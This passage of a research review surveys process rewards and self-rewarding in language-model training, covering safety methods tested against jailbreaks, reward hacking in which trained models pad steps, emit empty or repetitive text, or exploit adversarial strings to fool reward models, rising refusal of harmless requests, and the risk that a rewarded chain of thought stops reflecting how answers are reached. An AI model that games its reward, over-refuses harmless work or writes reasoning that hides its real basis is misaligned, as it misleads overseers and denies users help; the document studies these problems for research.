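where $v_i$ is its value so far, $n_i$ the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_i$ the number of visits to the step before it. The second term favours candidates that the search has rarely tried. If the parent step has 30 visits, a candidate with value 1.25 and 20 visits scores about 1.87, while one with value 0.8 and four visits scores about 2.18, so the search tries the second. It runs 200 times per prompt. With 10,000 ordinary and safety prompts in a round, that means the model writes and rates about two million answers.

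After three rounds of search and training, the researchers use the same trees to train a process reward model, which guides the language model's reasoning at test time. The labels for this reward model also come from the language model's own ratings. STAIR is therefore self-rewarding from the first round, so it can't show whether a separately supervised process reward model would have done better or worse.

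### What each part contributed

The main safety test is StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o grades how much each response helps with the request, and the score is one minus that grade, so 1 is best. The scores below are averages over two kinds of jailbreak, PAIR and PAP-Misrepresentation. The AlpacaEval column measures helpfulness as the win rate against GPT-4. All runs start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

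| Training | StrongReject | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4054 | 25.55% |
| None, but prompted to reason step by step | 0.3790 | 22.04% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, without reasoning | 0.4698 | 9.21% |
| Self-rewarding, without reasoning | 0.4633 | 26.41% |
| Reasoning format | 0.6536 | 31.21% |
| Format, then one round of whole-response DPO | 0.6663 | 32.87% |
| Format, then one round of step-level DPO | 0.6955 | 34.48% |
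| Format, then three rounds of step-level DPO | 0.8798 | 38.66% |
| The same, with beam search at test time | 0.9391 | – |

The score rises by 0.534 from the first row of the table to the last. When the parts are added in the table's order, the reasoning format contributes 0.248, whole-response DPO 0.013, the change from whole responses to steps 0.029, the next two rounds 0.184, and beam search 0.059. The format mattered even more for the other model tested, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, whose score rose from 0.3808 to 0.7356 with the format alone, then to 0.8486 after three rounds.

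The first stage teaches more than format. Its examples contain GPT-4o's analysis of thousands of harmful requests, so the model also learns what to look for. Asking the untrained model to reason lowered its score slightly. Skill at mathematical reasoning didn't protect against jailbreaks either, since a Llama model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.30 and 0.36 on the two tested. But the reasoning was probably more important than the extra data, because ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, including some jailbreaks with refusals written by GPT-4o, reached only 0.4698.

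The comparison between step-level and whole-response training is fairly well controlled, because both runs started from the same model and used the same number of pairs, drawn from the same search trees. Step-level training scored higher on StrongReject and on the three other tests reported, by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval, 1.5 on the harmful requests in XSTest and 0.3 on grade-school mathematics. The differences are small. StrongReject has 313 harmful instructions, and if the test used every one with both jailbreaks, the standard error of a difference between two models could be nearly 0.03, which is as large as step-level training's lead on that test.

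The step labels may also have been more accurate than the whole-response scores. A step's value averages the ratings of many final answers, whereas a whole response's score depends mainly on the rating of its own answer. If the model often misjudges single answers, averaging will remove some of the noise, which will help step-level training for a reason that has little to do with credit assignment. Scoring each whole response with the average of many ratings would separate the two effects.

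The whole-response run in the table is a much better comparison for step-level training than the self-rewarding baseline, because it differs from the step-level run mainly in the size of the unit. STAIR beats the self-rewarding baseline by 0.417 after the same number of rounds, but it was already 0.190 ahead before its first round of DPO. The baseline also never learned the reasoning format, and the two differ in their reward and in the use of tree search.

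### Rounds or more data?

The first round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. The second and third used new sets of the same size, plus 1,000 and 2,000 jailbreak prompts respectively. Some of the improvement on StrongReject could come from training on these jailbreak prompts. *STAIR* includes two controls that help separate this effect from other causes.

| Training after the reasoning format | StrongReject | XSTest, harmful requests refused | AlpacaEval |
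|---|---|---|---|
| First round's data, one pass | 0.6955 | 94.0% | 34.48% |
| First round's data, three passes | 0.6745 | 97.5% | 37.28% |
| All the prompts in a single round | 0.7342 | 90.0% | 36.96% |
| Three rounds | 0.8798 | 99.0% | 38.66% |

Training for longer on the same pairs didn't improve resistance to jailbreaks. Using all the prompts at once added 0.039 to the first round's score, and spreading them over three rounds added another 0.146, so most of the gain from later rounds came from repeating the cycle rather than from the extra prompts. Longer training did improve helpfulness, with three passes over the first round's data bringing the AlpacaEval score to within 1.4 points of the full method's.

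The researchers attribute the gain to better training data, since an improved model writes better candidates and may rate them more accurately. But each round also makes the newest model the reference for DPO, which lets the model move further from its starting point over successive rounds. Regenerating the data each round while keeping the original reference would show how much the fresh data contributes. Running three rounds with whole-response pairs would be just as useful, because the 0.03 lead in the first round could grow, stay the same or disappear.

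The test-time results also hint at the effect of step size. Best-of-N, which chooses among complete answers, and beam search, which guides the reasoning step by step, both raised StrongReject scores by about 0.06 and AlpacaEval scores by more than three points. Both methods used the same scorer, so step-by-step guidance seems to have added little beyond what best-of-N achieved.

### An independent test of STAIR

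*STAIR* used only the harmful requests in XSTest, leaving out the 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the Qwen version of STAIR on both kinds of request and on two strong automated attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and Adversarial Reasoning. The paper also tested its own method, also called ARMOR, whose steps can be checked against known answers.

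| Model | AutoDAN-Turbo, attacks that succeeded | Adversarial Reasoning, attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak, harmful requests answered | XSTest, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR, reasoning format only | 36% | 78% | 58.1% | 86.0% |
| STAIR, after DPO | 28% | 52% | 33.1% | 71.6% |
| ARMOR | 4% | 8% | 0.3% | 86.0% |

The rounds of DPO made STAIR safer on every test of harmful requests reported here, but it remained vulnerable to the stronger attack. Each attack figure is based on 50 harmful goals, so one success changes the figure by two percentage points. The DPO rounds also roughly doubled the share of harmless requests that STAIR refused, from 14.0% to 28.4% (35 to 71 requests). STAIR's own helpfulness tests didn't reveal this, probably because they use ordinary questions, few of which sound dangerous.

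The reward may have encouraged the model to refuse harmless questions. For such a question, a useful answer that the model correctly labels safe earns up to 3, and a refusal earns 1. If the model mislabels the useful answer as unsafe, the answer earns −3 and the refusal becomes the preferred response. This mistake lowers the score more for more helpful answers. In later rounds, a model that has learned to refuse more will write more refusals and may also judge more harmless answers unsafe, so the error could grow. The published tests don't show whether this happened, but relabelling the harmless prompts correctly and repeating the rounds would test it directly.

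### Steps with known answers

ARMOR avoids that mistake because its training data identifies which prompts are harmless. The model reasons about safety in three steps. It first identifies any strategy the prompt uses to disguise its purpose, then states the user's real intent, and finally checks that intent against a safety policy. A system prompt supplies the policy and a library of known strategies. The researchers built or labelled every training prompt so that each step has a known correct answer.

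After fine-tuning on such examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote four candidates for each step. GPT-4o scored the candidates from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the known answers. The search continued from both the best and the worst candidate, and step-level DPO then trained the model on about 3,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed. For the final answer to a harmless prompt, the safety part of the score was always positive, so safety could never make a useful answer rank below a refusal.

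ARMOR's scores, unlike STAIR's, measure whether the step itself is correct. A step that gets the user's intent wrong but still leads to a refusal would score high with STAIR and low with ARMOR.

ARMOR's strong results can't be confidently attributed to outside supervision, because ARMOR and the tested version of STAIR differ in too many other ways. ARMOR started from Qwen2.5 and STAIR from the older Qwen-2. ARMOR also trained on many more jailbreaks, including some from the training portion of WildJailbreak, and can consult its library when it answers. GPT-4o both scored the training steps and judged most of the test results, although telling a refusal from a harmful answer is fairly simple.

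Zhao and colleagues varied the steps and the system prompt. The figures below are the shares of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Version | PAIR | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the library and policy | 8.4% | 43.4% |
| ARMOR without the library or policy at test time | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| ARMOR trained without the strategy step | 13.1% | 5.2% |
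| ARMOR | 1.6% | 0.3% |

The training and the system prompt both contribute to the result. On WildJailbreak, the prompt cut harmful answers by 35 points in the original model, and the training without the prompt cut them by 52. Together they removed nearly all of them. Leaving out the strategy step hurt most on PAIR, where ARMOR then did worse than the original model with the library and policy in its prompt. These ablations test what the model reasons about. Replacing the step pairs with whole-response pairs would test the effect of step-level training, and replacing GPT-4o's scores with the model's own would test self-rewarding.

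Some evidence suggests that the step scores are informative. When a sampled strategy analysis scored higher, the intent analysis after it usually did too, and so did the final answer. The model gave a safe answer every time it identified the intent correctly. But this is a correlation, and easy prompts would produce it even if the first step had no effect on the second. Comparison with the model trained without a strategy step gives better evidence that the early reasoning matters.

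A variant called ARMOR-Think separates the rewards for safety and helpfulness more strictly. On a harmless prompt, the three safety steps are scored for accuracy and the final answer only for helpfulness. On a harmful prompt, all four parts are scored for safety. Putting the steps in the wrong format can cancel either reward. ARMOR-Think cut the length of the safety reasoning by two thirds and improved accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 84%. However, it answered 84.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, slightly fewer than ARMOR, compared with 96.8% for the original Qwen2.5 model. The variant also trained on ordinary reasoning examples from a DeepSeek-R1 model, which probably explains the gain in mathematics, so its results don't isolate the effect of separating the rewards.

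### Preferring early reflection

*SaRO* (Mou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses information about steps without giving any step its own reward. The model first learns to reason about safety from roughly 10,500 examples written by GPT-4o, and is then trained with DPO in two stages. The first stage uses 2,188 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response and the reasoning behind them. For the second, GPT-4o divides the reasoning behind the unsafe responses into steps and adds a reflection on safety after one of them. The model is trained to prefer reasoning in which this reflection comes earlier.

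Suppose two responses both end in refusal, but one reconsiders the request after its second step and the other only after its fourth. An outcome reward would score them equally, so it couldn't teach the model to prefer the one that reconsiders earlier, but SaRO's ranking can. The pairs contain complete responses, but if both open with the same two steps, DPO acts only from the point where one starts to reflect and the other continues.

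The table shows each model's average attack success rate across four benchmarks (WildJailbreak, Salad-Bench and the AutoDAN and PAIR parts of SG-Bench) and the share of harmless XSTest requests the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, attacks | Llama-3-8B, harmless refused | Qwen2-7B, attacks | Qwen2-7B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples without reasoning | 48.1% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 9.6% |
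| Safety examples with reasoning | 30.1% | 7.8% | 29.9% | 3.7% |
| With reasoning, then DPO on outcome pairs | 23.6% | 6.7% | 22.2% | 4.4% |
| The same, then DPO on early-reflection pairs | 18.1% | 7.4% | 13.6% | 5.2% |

Reasoning again made the largest difference, cutting the attack success rate by 18 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen. The first two rows use the same safety prompts, so this supports STAIR's finding with different models and data. Reasoning also roughly halved refusals of harmless requests. As in STAIR, prompting alone wasn't enough. Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about safety before answering raised the success rate of SG-Bench's PAIR attacks from 47.7% to 61.5%.

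Another experiment shows that the written reasoning itself can steer the answer. Mou and colleagues took harmful WildJailbreak requests that Llama-3-8B without the safety fine-tuning always answered harmfully. They added the fine-tuned model's reasoning after each request and let the original model finish the response. Harmful answers fell from 100% to 16.5%. The original model was unchanged, so the added reasoning must have caused the drop.

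The early-reflection pairs brought a further reduction of 5.5 points for Llama and 8.6 for Qwen, more than step-level training contributed in STAIR. But the extra stage added 11,598 pairs to the original 2,188, so the model had more than six times as many comparisons to learn from, all drawn from the same 580 requests. A fairer baseline would add the same number of outcome pairs from those requests.

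The pairs also taught the model to reflect on or correct its own responses more often. On 200 WildJailbreak prompts, the Llama model did so in 122 responses after the reasoning stage, 175 after DPO on outcome pairs and 194 after the early-reflection pairs. The later gain may come mostly from GPT-4o's examples of useful things to write, and little from finer credit assignment. It is a separate question whether rewarding such passages makes them a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

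The added reasoning makes responses longer. On a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model averaged 422 tokens with SaRO and 135 with safety training that used no reasoning. Choosing the shortest of five reasoned examples for the first training stage reduced SaRO's average to 232 tokens but raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 13.8% to 18.7%.

### When a step is a search

An agent that can search the web or a document collection may start assembling a harmful answer before writing it, by splitting a dangerous request into queries that each look harmless and then combining the results. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the ability to search raised its average rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks from 45.9% to 52.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate rose from 19.1% to 27.3%.

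COMPASS uses tree search to find sequences of actions that end in harm. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than the agent, scores unfinished attempts by how likely they are to end in a violation, and also rates the final answers. In each attempt that ends in harm, the method finds the first risky action and has the agent's original model write a safer replacement, which gives a step-level pair. Later risky actions and the harmful final answer provide further pairs. The method then uses DPO to train the agent on all these pairs together with ordinary search tasks.

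The score thus comes from outside the trained model, while the preferred action comes from a model like the one in training. But the pairs don't have to come from that exact model. The researchers generated all of them with Qwen and also used them to train Llama. Harmful responses fell from 27.3% to 14.6% for Llama and from 52.1% to 18.0% for Qwen. The main competing method, Safesearch, reached 24.8% and 20.0%, using reinforcement learning with rewards for the final answer and for the safety of each query. Safesearch used about nine times as many training questions, but the methods differ in algorithm and data as well as in which steps they score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step choice.

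A closer test keeps DPO but uses only pairs for the final answer, with ordinary search tasks making up the same share of the data. Shen and colleagues report that COMPASS was safer than this version and kept more of its ability to answer ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on the preferred actions alone also lowered the rate of harm, but at a greater cost to ordinary performance. The behaviour of the agents suggests one way in which the earlier pairs helped:

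| Training | Average steps, Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongReject | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.99 | 4.74 | 5.20 |
| DPO on final answers only | 3.77 | 3.86 | 4.28 |
| COMPASS | 2.58 | 2.78 | 3.48 |

Training on final answers shortened the average attempt by about one step, and adding pairs for earlier actions shortened it by about one more. On the first benchmark, agents were least harmful when they didn't search and most harmful when they sent at least one unsafe query. An agent that recognises a dangerous request early will stop searching and collect less material for a harmful answer. Final-answer pairs can only teach the agent to refuse after it has searched.

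This is a stronger case for step-level training than a chain of private reasoning, because an agent's early actions have effects of their own. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting actions at the right place and how much from training on more kinds of mistake. COMPASS also did better when its search used DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for unfinished attempts than when the same kind of search ran without them, and it needed less computation to find risky actions. Here the source of the score affected both which training pairs the search could find and which action each pair favoured.

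## How do process rewards and self-rewards fail under long training?

Both kinds of reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. A process reward model usually stays fixed during training, and the model being trained gradually learns to write text that scores well without solving the problem. A self-reward makes the model's already likely answers even more likely, including the wrong ones. In one study, using known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to keep process-reward training stable. In another, self-reward training on a large set of problems collapsed under nearly every setting but stayed stable on small sets.

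### Why adding up step scores backfires

When a step's credit includes the scores of all later steps, a solution can earn more by having more steps. Suppose a process reward model scores the five steps of the faulty bakery solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. Step 1 gets a credit of 3.2. If the model first restates the problem in three harmless steps worth 0.9 each, the opening step's credit rises to 5.9, although the answer is still 144 dollars. The lowest score is 0.1 in both versions, so a method based on the minimum gives no reason to pad. (Step splitting in *ScalePRM* exploited an average in a similar way.)

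Summing can also favour steps that merely look sensible. In *Stop Summation*, which introduced PURE, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) give an example from their own training. The model had to rotate one complex number around another. It wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, and the process reward model correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from PURE |
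|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. PURE makes all nine steps less likely and penalizes Step 5, the first mistake, the most.

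PURE approximates the minimum by rescaling each score $r_i$ in a solution of $n$ steps to

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and then adding up the rescaled scores as usual. A low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. The table uses $T = 1$, but the training runs used 0.1. At that setting, the formula would give each of Steps 1 to 5 about −0.66, so the sound planning would take as much blame as the first mistake. PURE therefore gives up some of the precision that step scores offer, and treats a failed solution rather as an outcome reward would.

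### How long does the minimum hold up?

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a process reward model they had built from PRM800K. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

| Base model | Before training | Checked answers only | Process scores only | Process scores, plus answers to 10% of problems |
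|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on process scores alone worked about as well as training on checked answers, and the runs that used process scores reached the same accuracy on MATH in about 30% as many updates. But at update 270 accuracy dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising, and Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that relied on process scores alone. The failure doesn't appear in the table, which reports the best checkpoint from each run. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

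The mixed method's five-point lead over checked answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it solved nine more of the 40 problems. Without that test, the lead is 0.6 points. The results on the other two models are better evidence, since the method still leads by roughly 3.5 points without AMC.

Late in training, the model stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't detect that a harmless opening is the entire response. Taking the minimum of the step scores doesn't help, because a response with no real steps has no bad step to lower the minimum.

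Checking responses against known answers doesn't prevent every failure either. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a mixed run, training collapsed at update 365. Some long, repetitive responses had reached the right answer, so the checker rewarded them, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses barely helped, because the model began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

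### How easy are process reward models to fool?

A better rule for combining scores can't correct errors in the scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution or changing its length usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. The results for errors were more worrying. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, the larger Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, but the Qwen model's score mostly stayed high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model rejected some of the altered solutions but still gave many others high scores.

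Next they searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions to AIME problems. For the small Skywork model, the string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems that the search hadn't used. Such strings consisted largely of formatting and connecting words like "Therefore". The search had much less effect on the larger Skywork model, whose best score was 0.35, up from 0.29. The Qwen model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

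Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to the fact that they used its lowest step score, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another step then scores lowest. But the larger Skywork model was also resistant, even though they used only its last score, so model size may matter as much.

Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems with process scores as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute about 43% of the increase to stylistic shortcuts. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. Training against the Qwen reward model produced very short responses that avoided errors by saying almost nothing, much like PURE's empty responses. So the Qwen reward model's resistance to planted tokens did not protect it against reinforcement learning. But AIME problems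 are very hard for a model as small as the one they trained, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them, and a stronger model might hack less.

### Letting the answer checker decide

DeepSeek cited reward hacking when it explained why it had trained R1 without a process reward model. VeriGate keeps the process reward model but limits when its scores count. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO. If all are right, the rewards have no effect. Only if all eight are wrong do the step scores take over, and step $j$ of solution $i$ then gets the advantage

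$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step of all eight solutions. Step scores can therefore rank wrong solutions, but can never make a wrong solution beat a right one.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule, the gate, with two ways of using the step scores. The figures are averages over their six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 24.8% with ordinary GRPO.

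| Use of the step scores | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per solution (the product of its scores) | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step (VeriGate) | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both methods did worse than GRPO. Adding the gate improved accuracy by 16.7 points in the first row and 6.1 in the second. With the gate in place, giving each step its own credit added only 1.1 points, so controlling when the scores counted mattered more.

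The paper's headline gains over GRPO are about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but these are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two thirds of the 3.0-point gain comes from one benchmark, AMC.

The gate also opens often, because before training the smaller model got no reward at all on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. The process scores also match correctness less well on DAPO-MATH, so they have the most influence where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling every credit in a group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. Padding a single solution changes only some of the credits, so it could still change the advantages.

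A second process reward model can help reveal reward hacking. The model trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen process reward model used in its training, but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, so it had evidently learned to score well on one particular reward model. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 from Qwen and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Its higher Math-Shepherd score is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because both models answered fewer than 2% of the test problems correctly.

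Another remedy is to use process rewards only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on gathering evidence but often stopped before finishing the edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided the harm, but the average score was only slightly higher than with outcome rewards alone (0.568 versus 0.559). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model trained to write critiques raised its process reward late in training by repeating the same criticism.

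### When the majority is wrong

Self-rewarding can fail without any such trick. Suppose a model answers the bakery problem ten times. Six responses give 144 dollars, three the correct 122 and one 94. Majority-vote training gives the six wrong responses a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.49, so under GRPO each 144 response has an advantage of +0.82 and each correct response has −1.22. If the rewards had come from an answer key, each correct response would have had an advantage of +1.53.

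He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeating this leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If the majority answer has probability $p$, one ideal update changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability goes from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds, while the right answer's falls from 30% to about 2%. Real training moves in the same direction by smaller steps.

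This is called sharpening, because the model concentrates on whatever it initially preferred. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. The second condition already assumes much of the conclusion, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

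In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The model became surer of its original answer on 22 problems, went from wrong to right on two, and went from right to wrong on one. However, sharpening on one problem can help with another. When the researchers trained the model on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it still learned to solve two other problems that it had got wrong before.

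### Rise and collapse

When the same Qwen3 model was trained with majority voting on a large set of about 17,000 problems, it at first matched or beat a version trained with known answers. Later, its accuracy fell while its voting reward kept rising. He et al. tried five kinds of self-reward and varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, but nearly every run deteriorated. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

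The form of the failure depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty, the reward Intuitor uses, deteriorated most slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Whether training stayed stable depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. Training was stable on sets of 128 or fewer but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. Repetition alone can't explain the collapse, because the stable runs repeated each problem more often. Every update used 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about 38 times in the set of 512.

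Training on small sets was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. In one run, the researchers chose 32 training problems on which the majority was almost always wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. In the size experiment, training on 512 problems moved the model's predictions twice as far from the original model's as training on 32 did. This limited change may explain why Zuo and colleagues got large gains by training directly on small test sets, though the safe size could well differ for other models.

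He and colleagues also found that the timing of the collapse predicted how much a model gained from ordinary training with known answers. They define the "model collapse step" as the update at which reward accuracy, the rate at which the voting rewards agree with those from an answer key, falls below 1%. Across seven models, a later collapse predicted a larger gain. The collapse step predicted gains better than checking whether a model can solve a problem in many attempts, and measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training did.

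The correlation may mostly reflect the difference between two groups of models, because with fast-training settings three collapsed at updates 14 to 22 and the other four at updates 112 to 195. The measure's definition also uses known answers, although the paper claims that it needs none.

Not every self-reward collapsed. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, He and colleagues had Qwen3 models check their own solutions. The checks became less accurate around update 200 but then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The model in training was still its own judge, but checking a sum is much easier than finding one. A base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts tested, whereas a model already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

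### Why more problems can make it worse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the collapse to parameters that many problems share. For example, a shared parameter might make the same number more likely as the answer to every problem. With $N$ problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives signal from all of them.

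Ding's simplified model has $N$ yes-or-no problems. The model's leaning on problem $i$ is $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is shared, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. A positive $z_i$ means that the model favours yes. On average, majority voting over three samples changes this leaning at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

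where $p$ is the probability of yes, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term strengthens the problem's own favourite answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second pushes every problem in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink.

If half the problems favour yes and half favour no, $\langle F \rangle$ starts near zero. But any small imbalance grows while the problems are undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79. Adding problems slows each one's progress towards a firm answer and gives the imbalance longer to grow. Above a critical number of problems, they all end up with the same answer:

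$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $G$ measures how undecided the problems are at the start, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a probability of 62% for each favourite answer, $G$ is about 0.51 and the formula gives roughly 510 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. Doubling $\lambda$ would cut the number to about a quarter. In these simulations, the initial favourite was right on 80% of problems. Training on fewer than $N_c$ problems left accuracy near 80%, while training on more reduced it to 50%, even as the voting reward approached its maximum.

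More data stops being dangerous when sharpening generalises, meaning that training on one problem also makes the model surer of its separate answers to others. Let $k_u$ be the strength of the common push, which was $\lambda^2$ above, and $k_s$ the strength of this protective effect, both measured relative to the problem-specific effect. Then

$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{G k_u - 2.6\,k_s}$$

In the example, $k_u$ is 0.01. A $k_s$ of 0.001 roughly doubles the critical number. Above about 0.002, no amount of data pushes the risk past the threshold for collapse, although in this model extra data doesn't reduce the risk either. The protection doesn't make the answers right, since it also strengthens wrong answers that are already favoured.

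Ding also trained small Transformers to judge whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. An ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A version in which no parameter could push all the answers in the same direction never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back made it collapse again. This is good causal evidence, though only for a simple task. Predictions made before training ranked the runs fairly well by risk, but they underestimated how often collapse occurred and were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

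A bonus for balancing yes and no answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern took over. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is unclear whether this mechanism explains the threshold that He and colleagues found.

### Frozen and moving scorers

A frozen process reward model keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, while the language model's solutions become less like those the reward model learned from. Longer training gives the language model more time to find those weaknesses. Updating the reward model can help. PRIME does this with checked answers, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, which trains the two models together for this reason.

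A self-scorer is already up to date, but it makes the same mistakes as the model that writes the answers. As a mistake becomes more common, it gets more votes. Asking the model to vote again won't expose the mistake, whereas a second process reward model did expose the hacking in the VeriGate experiment. Updating a scorer therefore helps only if it adds information the model doesn't already have, such as a checked answer or an easy calculation.

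None of the studies discussed here trained the same model with a frozen process reward model and with a self-reward under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues came closest by comparing PRIME and SPRO, but PRIME updates its scorer, and both methods also used an answer checker. PURE's run without known answers failed at update 270, and the most stable self-rewarding runs lasted about 1,000 updates. The runs used different models, problems and batch sizes, so these figures don't show that self-rewards last longer.

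## Does rewarding the reasoning make a model easier to oversee?

Rewarding the reasoning can make a model easier to oversee if the reward is for a solution people will read or an action they can judge before seeing its results. Rewarding a private chain of thought is riskier, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while basing its answer on something else. The evidence for the benefit is limited and comes mainly from a 2022 study of grade-school mathematics and a few deliberately simple experiments from 2025. OpenAI's current guidelines keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that set rewards.

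### The case for approving each step

In a 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise how a system works as well as what it achieves. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system will raise the measure in whatever way is easiest, possibly by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If people approve each step because they understand why it makes sense, the system has less to gain from making the final result look good.

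They also point out that some outcomes, such as whether a thirty-year forecast comes true, arrive too late to train on. A person can still check the steps of a piece of work, such as whether a review of the evidence on iron supplements searched for relevant trials and excluded the badly run ones.

Lightman and colleagues made a similar argument for language models, that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They added that safety methods often reduce performance, but this one had improved it in their mathematics tests. However, they only tested how well the method selects among finished solutions, not whether a model learns to reason more soundly.

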